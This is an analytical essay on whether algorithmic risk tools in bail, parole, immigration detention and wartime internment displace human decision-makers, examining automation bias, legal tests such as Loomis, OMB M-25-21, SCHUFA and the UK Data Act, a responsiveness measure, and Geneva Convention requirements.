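# Algorithmic tools in detention decisions: can they assist without displacing the human decision-maker?

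## How detention decisions are made and where algorithms enter them

Algorithmic tools in detention decisions are formulas and computer systems that help officials decide whom to seize, hold and release. Courts, parole boards and immigration authorities in the United States already use them, and armed forces have begun to consider them. The law usually assigns detention decisions to a human decision-maker, such as a judge, officer or board member, who may accept or reject the tool's advice. Critics fear that the tool can displace this person by in effect settling the outcome, even though the person formally decides. This can happen, for instance, when a busy judge signs whatever the tool proposes.

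### Settings and decision-makers

In pretrial release decisions, a judge decides whether a person charged with a crime waits for trial at home or in jail. American judges do this millions of times a year, and they must estimate whether the defendant will flee or commit another crime (Deeks, *Predicting Enemies*, 2018). The choice is often less stark. In Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, the judge at a first hearing chooses between release on the person's signature and cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2025). Some people pay the bail and go home, while others receive a signature release but stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

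Later in the process, a parole board makes a similar decision about whether and when it can safely release a prisoner before their sentence ends.

Immigration detention is civil, and its lawful purpose is to prevent flight or danger while the government tries to deport someone. In the United States, an officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) makes the first decision, and a supervisor can overrule it. Under earlier administrations, detainees could generally then ask an immigration judge for release on bond. The present administration denies many of them that hearing, arguing that a 1996 statute makes their detention mandatory. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to rule on the policy, which affects tens of thousands of people, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy* (2026). The Korea Times' *US Supreme Court to review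 indefinite immigrant detention* (2026) reports that ICE held about 66,000 people in July. Where detention is mandatory, an estimate of flight risk or danger has little bearing on whether someone is held.

Internment is detention without criminal charge, for security reasons, in armed conflict. A state may intern a civilian only if its security requires it, and a court or board must review the case, in principle every six months. Bridgeman (2019) observes that such a review would ordinarily involve assessing the threat the person poses. The United States also set up review boards for people it held in Iraq, in Afghanistan and at Guantanamo Bay, in conflicts with armed groups rather than states, though it treated those reviews as policy rather than a legal duty. Deeks puts the number of people US forces detained in Afghanistan and Iraq at 150,000 or more.

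A state may hold captured members of the enemy's armed forces as prisoners of war until active hostilities end, based on their status alone. A forecast of what a prisoner would do after release therefore has almost no bearing on the decision.

In war, all of these decisions follow a capture, which happens in the field before any board or court has looked at the case. Soldiers and their commanders decide whether to capture someone, often quickly, by asking who the person is and whether they have grounds to hold him or her.

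### One case from data to review

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk assessment tool, meaning a formula or trained model that estimates a person's future conduct from facts about them. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it, and Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide in pretrial cases. It is a convenient example because its workings are public. Suppose police arrest a 24-year-old man for theft. He has another charge pending and missed a court date three years ago.

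The first step is to gather data. The Public Safety Assessment's formula uses nine factors concerning age, the current offence, criminal history and past attendance at court, but not race or gender, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that helps courts use the tool.

The tool then assigns points to each factor and uses them to give the person a score, which is a number or category, for each of three outcomes: missing court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. The first two scores run from 1 to 6, and the third is a yes or a no. According to the table of factors in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the man's pending charge counts toward all three outcomes, but his old missed court date counts toward only one. The scores are not probabilities. In the places where researchers built and tested the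 formula, people with a 1 on both scales succeeded about 90 percent of the time. A county that adopts the PSA does not know its own rates until it has used the tool and counted the results.

The threshold is the score at which the advice changes, for example from release to detention. Local judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and other officials set it outside the formula, by drawing up a grid that matches each pair of scores to a level of supervision. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* lets them choose even the colours of the boxes. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance recommends a similar grid, from Mesa County in Colorado, because each box has a clear preferred outcome.

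A recommendation is the action the tool proposes once officials have applied thresholds and policy rules to the score. The policy rules can matter as much as the score. For example, a person with no record who is charged with first-degree violence will score very low, so many counties instruct judges to consider the strictest level of supervision for such charges regardless of the score. Counties also differ in what they let the tool recommend. APPR's grid does not include detention because the judge consults it only after deciding to release. Dane County uses a fixed formula that combines the three scores with other information and recommends either a signature release or cash bail.

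The judge then decides. Besides the score, the judge may have the police report, both sides' arguments, and information about the defendant's job, family and housing. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override.

The last step is review. A higher court may review a bail order, a supervisor or an immigration judge may review an ICE officer's decision, and a board may review an internment. A reviewer who receives the same score as the original decision-maker, without the facts behind it, will have difficulty noticing an error in the data.

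### Four kinds of tool

The PSA makes a prediction, and the local grid turns it into a recommendation. Distinguishing the two functions is useful because they fail in different ways and an official can check one more fully than the other.

Some tools, such as biometric systems, identify people by comparing a fingerprint, an iris or a face with stored records. Whether someone is the person on a list is already a fact when the check is made. A wrong match can still lead officials to detain the wrong person, but other evidence of identity can expose the mistake.

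Predictions of conduct cannot be checked in this way, because the conduct has not happened yet. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which many American parole authorities use, estimates whether a prisoner will offend again from answers about criminal history, work, money, family, friends and drug use. An official can verify those answers, but nobody can verify the forecast for an individual prisoner at the hearing.

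Tools that recommend an action add a rule for turning scores into recommendations. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), in use since 2012, scores a person's danger and flight risk, then recommends to officers whether to detain them. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained the RCA's scoring rules through Freedom of Information Act requests and a lawsuit. They call the RCA the largest risk assessment tool in the country.

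Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can search or summarise a long file. A summary can influence a decision even if it gives no score or recommendation. If it omits the only witness who supports the detainee, an official who reads only the summary will not learn of that witness. A language model can also make the prediction itself. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested one in place of the Dane County judge, and it sorted defendants less accurately than the judge did.

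Armed forces' use of these tools is harder to establish. Jelena Pejic, a former senior legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* that she found hardly any public record of such tools in military detention apart from biometrics. She also knew of no publicly confirmed case in which an algorithm alone determined the detention decision.

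### Thresholds and two kinds of error

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 arrested people, 50 score 6, 100 score 5, 150 score 4 and the remaining 700 score 3 or less. If the county sets the threshold for recommending detention at 5, the tool recommends detaining 150 people. If the county lowers the threshold to 4, the tool recommends detaining 300, although the people and the predictions about them are the same. The threshold is therefore a policy choice, and a judge who sees only the word "detain" cannot tell whether the recommendation results from a high score or a low threshold.

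Suppose also that one in five of the people who score 4 would commit a crime if released. If judges follow the advice, the lower threshold prevents 30 false negatives (people treated as safe who then do harm) but adds 120 false positives (people treated as dangerous who would have done no harm). Statistics cannot settle whether that is a good exchange. Pejic argues that in internment a model should not recommend detention without very high confidence. In a 2019 blog post, Deeks asked how many false positives armed forces will tolerate and whether those false positives will damage their campaign.

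A false negative becomes public when a released defendant commits a crime, but nothing reveals the mistake when a harmless defendant is jailed. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, because the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can observe. It complicates every attempt to measure the accuracy of a tool or a judge. It may also push judges toward caution, and Deeks reports that some scholars of bail believe judges have incentives to refuse release.

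Evans and Koulish found that ICE changed the RCA's points for certain offences and its cut-offs between risk levels, so that characteristics previously rated as a low danger were rated as a moderate one. ICE went further in 2017. Until then the RCA could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) records that after the change it never recommended release. Officers could still order release, but only against the tool's advice or without its support.

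### The case for the tools

Supporters of algorithmic tools make three claims, some stronger than others. The simplest is that the tools are fast, because a formula scores a case in moments. McGregor (2019) notes that governments often cite efficiency to justify predictive tools.

A second argument for using algorithms is consistency. Two judges may treat similar defendants differently, whereas a fixed formula gives the same facts the same score. APPR cites research suggesting that its grid makes decisions more uniform, though APPR also promotes the grid. Hackett and Comninos, who work for the ICRC, accept in *Outsourcing humanity* (2025) that a tool might be more consistent than people, but they don't think it follows that the tool is impartial. A formula built on biased records can repeat the bias just as consistently. They also think a human must make the legal determination, even when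 a machine recommends it.

Better prediction would be the most valuable gain, and one impressive result suggests it is possible. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on more than 500,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and compared its choices with those of the judges. According to Deeks, the model would have cut crime by about 20 percent by changing who was detained, without detaining more people. Because the study compared the model with past decisions, it does not show what judges would have done if they had seen the model's advice.

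The debate extended to military detention in armed conflict in 2018, when Deeks predicted in *Predicting Enemies* that militaries would adapt bail and parole tools for their own detainees. A workshop at Harvard Law School that December led to a 2019 series on the ICRC's blog, in which Deeks, McGregor and Bridgeman discussed the issue.

Bridgeman doubted that anyone could build a usable model for wartime detention. A trained model works when new cases resemble the old ones, but in war, alliances shift and the signs of hostility change with them. The builders would also need to know which earlier captures had been correct. Deeks was more hopeful about long conflicts, in which a military learns about local loyalties and what people do after release. She suggested that good records on the tens of thousands of people US forces held and released in Iraq might have improved later decisions. Like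 the bail data, however, such records could not show what the people still in custody would have done if released.

### Displacement and automation bias

A judge once objected to Deeks that these tools are unfair in principle, because they score a person based on what others have done. Deeks replied, in part, that judges also generalise from defendants they remember, and that officials would use the tool as a guide, which leaves them room to consider things the formula omits, such as remorse. The second reply fails if officials adopt every recommendation in practice, because then remorse cannot affect the decision, however much discretion they have on paper.

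The main psychological concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own information or judgement. Suppose an officer reads a detainee's file and thinks him harmless, then sees a high risk score and orders detention without finding any new reason for it. Even if the score was right, the officer has stopped using the knowledge that justified having a person decide.

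People also make the opposite mistake and give good advice too little weight. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that an accurate tool will not improve decisions if the person using it selectively ignores its recommendations. A judge who follows every recommendation to detain but ignores every recommendation to release will detain everyone whom either the judge or the tool alone would have detained.

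## When does advice become the decision?

Legislatures, courts and agencies have tried to define how far a tool may influence a decision that a person is meant to make. Their tests lead to different results, even in a simple case. Suppose a tool recommends that an immigration officer detain a man. The officer sees the recommendation and the score, types two reasons (an old conviction and no fixed address) and signs one minute later. The officer has the legal power to refuse, but both reasons were already factored into the score.

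The five tests below all come from civilian law and were written with sentencing, consumer credit and public administration in mind, rather than capture or internment.

### A human signs last

The simplest test is whether a person takes the final step. The officer passes because nobody can detain the man until the officer signs, and would pass even without looking at the screen before signing.

British law comes close to this test for the intelligence services. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision by these services is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Even an opportunity that nobody uses keeps a decision from counting as entirely automated. The test offers certainty, since anyone can check whether a signature exists. But it cannot detect displacement, because a person still formally makes the decision.

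### The score is not the sole or determinative basis

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the use in sentencing of COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool whose maker keeps its weights secret. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report in which COMPAS rated him high risk. Loomis argued that the judge's use of the rating violated his right to due process, partly because he could not examine the formula.

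The court upheld the sentence but set limits. A judge may consider the score, but may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must carry warnings, for example that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. According to Wikipedia's article *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in place.

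Some pretrial release statutes have similar wording. Illinois, for example, prohibits courts from using a risk assessment tool as the sole basis for denying release.

The officer easily passes the "sole basis" version, because the form contains two other reasons. "Determinative" is harder to apply. On one natural reading, a score is determinative if the decision would have been different without it. Loomis's sentencing judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The officer could say the same about the detention, and nobody could disprove it. The typed reasons don't help much, because a reviewer cannot tell whether the officer weighed the conviction or copied it from the tool's output.

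Two of the Wisconsin justices wanted clearer limits. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately because the majority had used "consider" and "rely on" interchangeably. In her view, judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that such limits would change much. He predicted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that a high score would still make a person much less likely to avoid prison, other things being equal.

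### The output is not "a principal basis"

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) chose a broader test in April 2025. Its memorandum M-25-21 classes a use of AI as high-impact when the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. Because a decision can have several principal bases, a use can be high-impact even when the decision also rests on other reasons. Under the memorandum, a use can also be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The memorandum presumes that risk assessments for bail, parole and immigration detention are high-impact, although an agency can decide otherwise if it documents why.

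The officer's tool would probably be high-impact. The officer spent a minute on the case and typed only facts that the score already included, so the score seems to have been the principal basis for the decision.

The classification gives the agency duties, such as testing the tool before use, assessing its impact, training its operators and offering a human review or appeal where appropriate, but it would not make the man's detention unlawful. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had met these duties or stop using the tool, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of the duties. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report on testing, training, appeals and similar safeguards only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory,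 so the inventories reveal little about military detention.

Another gap is that the memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by humans. The memorandum may therefore not cover a points formula such as ICE's Risk Classification Assessment, however closely officers follow it.

Each agency classifies its own tools, and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, has cited human review as a reason to class some of them as not high-impact. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, counted 238 uses of AI in the department's January 2026 inventory. DHS classed 55 as high-impact. Another 49 were presumed high-impact, but DHS determined that they were not.

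One of those 49 is ELITE, a tool that extracts addresses from records to give ICE officers enforcement leads. DHS justifies the classification by saying that the output is limited to address data and that officers review and validate it before deciding what to do.

Hendrix also reports that more than 80 percent of the risk management fields in the inventory appear to be empty. Much of this follows from how the uses are classified. If only the 55 high-impact uses had to complete those fields, 77 percent of entries would leave them blank even with perfect compliance.

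Emily Froude, a research analyst at the legal organisation Democracy Forward, criticises the department's reasoning in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (September 2026). She argues that people cannot review an output independently of its influence, because by the time they see it, the system has selected the sources and left things out, and they cannot unsee the result. She considers "principal basis" a loophole, because an agency can always claim that the human who made the final call was the real basis. Her main example is a border surveillance tower that alerts agents when it detects a person. DHS maintains that the tower only alerts agents, but Froude replies that they cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

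The best reply is that this argument would apply to all advice, not only to algorithmic tools. A judge cannot unsee a prosecutor's argument or a probation officer's report either, and both the prosecutor and the probation officer choose what to leave out. If any influence counted as displacement, officials could stay independent only by remaining uninformed.

The reply rebuts Froude's general claim about influence, because M-25-21 does not treat every influence as a principal basis. But the reply does not justify the department's reliance on human review, because M-25-21 expressly allows a use with human oversight to be high-impact. The department's point about addresses is stronger because it concerns what the tool contributes, though an address can still determine whose door officers knock on.

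The reply also does not answer Froude's tower example. An agent who receives an alert can check whether the figure is a person, but cannot check the people the system failed to flag. A detention tool could create the same problem if a review board examined only the internees the tool had listed as possibly safe to release. The board would never notice a harmless person left off the list.

### The decision does not "draw strongly" on the score

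The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered how this rule applies when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

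The court ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to.

The officer who signs in one minute probably draws strongly on the score. If so, under the court's reasoning, the automated decision would have been made before the officer opened the screen. The ruling applies to detention only by analogy, because it concerned consumer credit. Police and criminal justice authorities fall under a separate EU directive, which has a similar rule on automated decisions.

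The court did not say how strong the reliance must be, and its wording also covers careful reliance. An officer who spends a day checking the facts behind a score, then follows it because those facts are correct, may draw on it as strongly as one who follows it without opening the file.

### Human involvement is meaningful

The UK's new rules on automated decisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated when it lacks "meaningful human involvement", but does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, which would include a risk score. A minister can also make regulations that specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

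Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains that a decision falls outside the rules if a human reviews it and has discretion to alter it, rather than rubber-stamping it. The officer in the example had that discretion but may have rubber-stamped the recommendation anyway. Whether that happened depends on what the officer did before signing, which the form would not show. A minute is plenty of time to sign if the officer had interviewed the man for an hour that morning and reached a view before opening the tool, but it is too short to read the file if the officer had never heard of him.

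In March, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), its draft guidance on the new rules. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected the final version that summer. The draft does not cover police or intelligence work, which the ICO covers in separate guides. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

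A decision that fails the test is usually still allowed. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator's view that the Act replaces a prohibition that had exceptions with "a right of challenge with safeguards". The organisation must tell the affected person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data.

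The amended *Data Protection Act 2018* gives police forces more latitude by letting them dispense with these safeguards where necessary, for instance to protect an investigation or public security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. In a detention case, the person might already be in a cell before anyone gives the decision real thought.

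### Measuring responsiveness

"Determinative", "principal", "strongly" and "meaningful" are all matters of degree, and none of these tests includes a way to measure that degree. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, offer a concept that can be used to measure it. They assume that each judge has a default decision, the one he or she would make without the tool. If the tool's recommendation matches the default, the judge makes that decision. If the two differ, the judge follows the tool with a certain probability, which Raji and Liu call responsiveness.

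The agreement rate follows from this model. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the person's own judgement would match the tool, and let *J* be responsiveness. The decision matches the recommendation in all of the first group and in a fraction *J* of the rest:

agreement rate = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *J*

The table applies the formula to three hypothetical officers who each decide 1,000 cases.

| Own judgement matches the tool (*a*) | Responsiveness (*J*) | Agreement rate | Decisions the tool changed |
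|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 73% | 30 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 97% | 270 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 97% | 0 |

The two officers each override the tool 30 times, an agreement rate of 97 percent, so their records look the same. Yet the tool changed 270 of one officer's decisions and none of the other's. A high agreement rate by itself therefore can't show whether an officer defers to the tool or would have reached the same conclusions without it.

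This affects the evidence in both court cases. In *SCHUFA*, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. That is a high agreement rate, but lenders might have refused many of the same people without the score. In *Loomis*, the opinion mentions that Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases. Staff who met that expectation would have had no responsiveness if *a* was 0.90, but would have followed the tool in 80 percent of disagreements if *a* was 0.50.

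A low agreement rate is more informative than a high one because, as Raji and Liu point out, responsiveness can never exceed the agreement rate. If an officer's decisions match the tool in 60 percent of cases, the officer follows it in at most 60 percent of disagreements.

To calculate responsiveness, an agency has to find out what its officers would decide without the tool. It could hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases and count how often the officers' decisions match it anyway. If they match in 70 percent of those cases and 97 percent of the others, the tool has raised agreement by 27 of a possible 30 percentage points, a responsiveness of 0.90. Officers could instead record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, but some may then be reluctant to change their minds.

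Both methods have limits. The formula assumes that nobody who would have made the recommended decision on their own rejects it because they distrust the tool. Raji and Liu also expect responsiveness to vary with how often a judge sees the tool, which complicates any trial. An officer who has used a tool for ten years may have absorbed its rules. Their own judgement would then match the recommendation more often, and measured responsiveness would miss this influence.

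A single average can also hide a bias in one direction. Suppose an officer disagrees with the tool in 300 cases. In 150 of them, the tool recommends detention and the officer would have chosen release. In the other 150, it recommends release and the officer would have chosen detention. If the officer follows 90 percent of the recommendations to detain but only 10 percent of those to release, average responsiveness is 0.50, but the tool has led to 135 extra detentions and only 15 extra releases. An agency should therefore measure the two directions separately.

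### When following the tool is justified

If a decision-maker often changes their mind after seeing a tool's advice, that is a warning sign that the tool is displacing them, but it can also be good judgement when the advice is sound. The important questions are whether the tool is right when its advice differs from the decision-maker's own view, and whether the decision-maker has checked that it is.

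If the tool is right in 90 of 100 disagreements, an officer who always follows it makes 90 correct decisions, and one who always ignores it makes 10. A third officer checks each file, follows the tool in 88 of the 90 cases where it is right, and rejects its advice in 5 of the 10 where it is wrong. This officer makes 93 correct decisions and follows the tool 93 times, a responsiveness of 0.93. The best decision-maker of the three is nearly as responsive as the officer who always follows the tool. Unlike the other two, the third officer follows the tool at a higher rate when it is right than when it is wrong.

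The example assumes that someone can tell which decisions were correct. For detention decisions, the selective labels problem often makes that impossible. An agency can still check the facts the tool relied on. If it finds that officers follow recommendations based on someone else's criminal record as readily as any others, the officers are not checking those facts.

Some writers would give the tool a larger role than the official. Frankel's (2026) essay argues that human decision-making in immigration is so flawed that more AI, with suitable guardrails, may protect people from cruelty, implicit bias and political interference. Frankel suggests that humans should no longer make first-level decisions. On this view, low responsiveness could be a fault, because it would let an official's prejudice override a fairer recommendation.

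The argument depends heavily on who controls the tool. After ICE changed its Risk Classification Assessment so that it could no longer recommend release, an officer who followed every recommendation would have carried out a political decision rather than resisted it. Frankel acknowledges the danger of political actors controlling AI, and the proposed guardrails would have to prevent such changes. Until they do, an official who can recognise and refuse a bad recommendation remains a useful protection.

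### Conditions for real judgement

To do this, an official first needs authority. *Humans in the lead* (LOTI and Shoosmiths, 2026), on automated decisions in the UK, advises that human review must be more than a token gesture. A reviewer who can comment on a detention but cannot stop it provides little more than a token review. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that a human must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect. This timing matters even more when the decision is to detain someone.

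The official also needs information beyond the score, including the facts behind it and any evidence the tool ignores. For example, ICE's Hurricane Score estimated whether people released under supervision would abscond. According to *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026), the formula took account of how closely ICE was already monitoring the person. Stricter supervision therefore raised the score, which could then justify even stricter supervision. An officer who knows this can discount the score instead of mistaking ICE's own earlier decision for new evidence of risk.

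Reading those facts takes time. An officer with 200 files to finish in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, even if the rules require independent judgement. No fixed minimum would suit every case, since some files are short and some officers already know the person. But Mackler warns that a rushed or deferential reviewer can miss errors and has no room to consider the parts of a person's life that a score cannot capture, such as ties to family and community.

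Competence means knowing what the score measures, where the threshold lies and which errors are common. Even senior judges can lack this knowledge. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the Wisconsin Supreme Court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in *Loomis*. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how the tool worked and received few answers. The court had also refused to let the company that made COMPAS file a brief explaining it.

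Finally, officials must be able to disagree with the tool without being punished for it. In its guide to COMPAS, the manufacturer urges agencies to encourage staff to override the score when their professional judgement differs. Encouragement will achieve little if the office makes disagreeing harder or riskier than agreeing. Suppose an officer can accept a recommendation to detain with one click, but needs a written explanation and a supervisor's approval to reject it. If the released person then commits a crime, the officer is on record as having overridden the tool, whereas an officer who detains a harmless person can blame the tool. Under those incentives, even an officer with full authority, a complete file and enough time has good reason to accept the recommendation.

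## What the law of armed conflict and human rights law require of the person who decides

The treaties on detention in war set the question that a state must answer before it interns someone, and they give the internee a right to have another body review the answer. They do not mention algorithms, and they contain no test of how much a tool may contribute to a decision. An officer who keeps full control over a tool can therefore still break the law by answering an easier question than the one in the treaty.

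### The questions in the treaties

Most of the rules on interning civilians are in the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which the United Kingdom reproduces in its *Geneva Conventions Act 1957*. The Third Geneva Convention covers prisoners of war. Additional Protocol I of 1977 adds guarantees for everyone detained in a conflict between states, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) applies in peace as well as war.

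| Provision | Question for the decision-maker | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Convention, Articles 42 and 43 (a state's own territory) | Does the state's security make it "absolutely necessary" to intern a civilian? | A court or administrative board reconsiders the internment as soon as possible, then at least twice a year |
| Fourth Convention, Article 78 (occupied territory) | Is internment necessary "for imperative reasons of security"? | The internee can appeal, and a competent body then reviews the case every six months if possible |
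| Third Convention, Article 5 | If there is doubt, does a captured person who took part in the fighting qualify as a prisoner of war? | The person has a prisoner of war's protection until a competent tribunal decides |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 75(3) | Do the circumstances that justified the detention still exist? | The authority promptly tells the detainee the reasons, in a language he or she understands |
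| ICCPR, Article 9 | Is the detention arbitrary? | The detainee can ask a court to rule on whether the detention is lawful |

A risk score has no bearing on whether someone is a prisoner of war. It cannot give a civilian that status or take it away from an army cook. Teferra (2016), in *National security and the right to liberty in armed conflict*, explains that the law presumes that holding prisoners of war is necessary, so the state does not have to prove it.

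The state must have a security reason each time it detains a civilian, but the Fourth Geneva Convention does not list which reasons are acceptable. According to *GC IV*, an EJIL: Talk! post on the ICRC's updated commentary on the convention, direct participation in the fighting would certainly suffice, and gathering operational intelligence, financing particular military operations or training people for them may also suffice. Orkin (2024), in *The internment of protected persons and the Fourth Geneva Convention*, cites the standard that the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set in the *Delalić* case. The state needs "serious and legitimate reasons" to think that the civilian may seriously harm its security, for instance through sabotage or espionage.

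The security interests that can justify internment also depend on where it takes place. A state may rely on broad national security interests in its own territory. In occupied territory, according to Teferra, internment serves mainly to protect the occupying forces and their administration, and the occupier may not invoke its wider national interests. A tool trained to find general threats to the state could therefore flag people in occupied territory whom the occupier has no ground to intern under Article 78.

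### Danger and necessity

Internment and assigned residence (an order to live in a particular place) are the most severe security measures the Fourth Convention allows. A state may use either only if milder measures are inadequate. Orkin's examples of milder measures are duties to register with the police, carry identity papers or give up weapons. The ICRC's *Internment pursuant to the Fourth Geneva Convention during an international armed conflict* (2024), which describes Norwegian practice, adds orders to leave an area or report regularly to the police. On that reading, a state may intern a person only if such measures cannot deal with the threat that person poses.

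A score that estimates danger does not show whether a measure less severe than internment would be enough. Suppose a tool gives two men the same score because each has a 30 percent chance of helping to sabotage a railway within a year if the authorities leave him alone. One man lives beside the line, and his only contact in the sabotage group is a neighbour. If the authorities order him to leave the area and report to the police every week, his risk falls to 2 percent. The other man organises the group by telephone, and the same orders would reduce his risk only to 28 percent. Internment may be absolutely necessary for the organiser, but it is hard to see how it could be for the first man. An officer who sees only the scores has no reason to treat the two men differently.

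A more complex tool could try to estimate each person's risk under each measure. Its builders would need records of similar people who had lived under those measures, and the records would be misleading if officials had used the mild measures only for people they already thought harmless.

Even with perfect estimates, someone must still make the legal judgement whether a remaining risk of 2 percent makes internment absolutely necessary or is one that a state at war must accept. If the tool applies a threshold, whoever set it has already made that judgement for everyone, without knowing anything about the neighbour.

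The need for internment can also end while the tool's score stays the same. Article 132 of the Fourth Geneva Convention requires release as soon as the reasons for internment no longer exist. If a man carried messages for an armed unit that has since disbanded, the state may have to free him even though his own record has not changed. A board that only reruns the tool every six months with the same data will get the same score.

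A score also cannot show why the authorities want to hold someone. Orkin points out that the convention does not permit internment to punish or intimidate people, or to put political pressure on the enemy. A state that interned a village mayor to make his brother surrender would violate the law even if the mayor had a high score.

### Individual decisions and gaps in the text

Article 42 does not expressly require a separate decision for each person. At the diplomatic conference of 1949, states rejected a proposal to require an individual determination at the outset, because a country at war might urgently need to detain large numbers of people before it could examine each case. The Yugoslavia tribunal and the ICRC have since interpreted the convention to require individual decisions, as have Denmark, Belgium and Norway in their military manuals. Orkin concludes that a state that interns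 many civilians at once must ultimately establish grounds for interning each of them.

This interpretation matters for algorithmic tools because they make it easy to process people in bulk. If an officer signs a list of 400 names and nobody has considered whether each internment is necessary, the state has not made 400 individual determinations, even though the tool scored each person separately.

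The convention also does not specify when internment begins. Pejic (2024), in *Civilian internment in international armed conflict*, proposes that a detained civilian count as an internee after two weeks at the latest, unless the authorities have released the person or designated them a criminal suspect. Without such a limit, soldiers can hold someone for weeks before anyone makes a formal decision, and until then the detainee has no decision to appeal. If a tool flagged the person, the flag may be the only recorded reason for the detention.

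The convention also does not expressly regulate the internment of civilians whom an army detains during an invasion, before it has established an occupation. The ICRC argues in its updated commentary that Article 78 can apply from the invasion onward. A post on EJIL: Talk! supports this view but accepts that others may contest it as a matter of binding law.

The rules are much less detailed for non-international armed conflicts, which are fought between states and armed groups or among armed groups. According to EJIL: Talk!, the war in Afghanistan was a conflict between states only until June 2002 and a non-international one after that. The treaties for non-international conflicts require humane treatment but do not set out grounds or procedures for internment. The ICRC's *Concluding report on persons deprived of their liberty* (2015) lists both among the areas where the law needs strengthening.

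Lawyers disagree about whether the law of armed conflict authorises internment in non-international armed conflicts. Some infer that it does from Additional Protocol II of 1977, which protects people "interned or detained" in these conflicts. Teferra rejects the inference because a law can regulate a practice without authorising it. The law of armed conflict regulates how states fight, for example, but does not authorise them to start a war. Teferra still concludes that states may detain people for security reasons in these conflicts, within limits that come partly from human rights law.

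The ICRC recommends "imperative security reasons" as the minimum standard in every kind of conflict, in guidelines that Orkin describes as based on both law and policy. An army could build that standard into a tool for a non-international conflict, but no treaty article sets it for such conflicts, so the army would have to defend the choice on other grounds.

### When detention is arbitrary

Human rights law fills part of the gap. Article 9 of the ICCPR prohibits arbitrary detention, and many lawyers think that customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, also forbids it in armed conflict. Security detention is not arbitrary in itself, and Teferra cites the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the covenant, as accepting national security as a possible ground. However, some states deny that their human rights obligations apply when they detain people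 abroad, so those detainees may find it hard to rely on the covenant.

The committee explained in *Marques de Morais v. Angola* (2005) that detention can be arbitrary even when domestic law permits it, if it is inappropriate, unjust or unpredictable, or if it lacks due process. Pre-trial detention must also be reasonable and necessary in all the circumstances, for example to prevent flight or interference with evidence. As under the Fourth Convention, a high probability of future harm is relevant but does not by itself justify detention.

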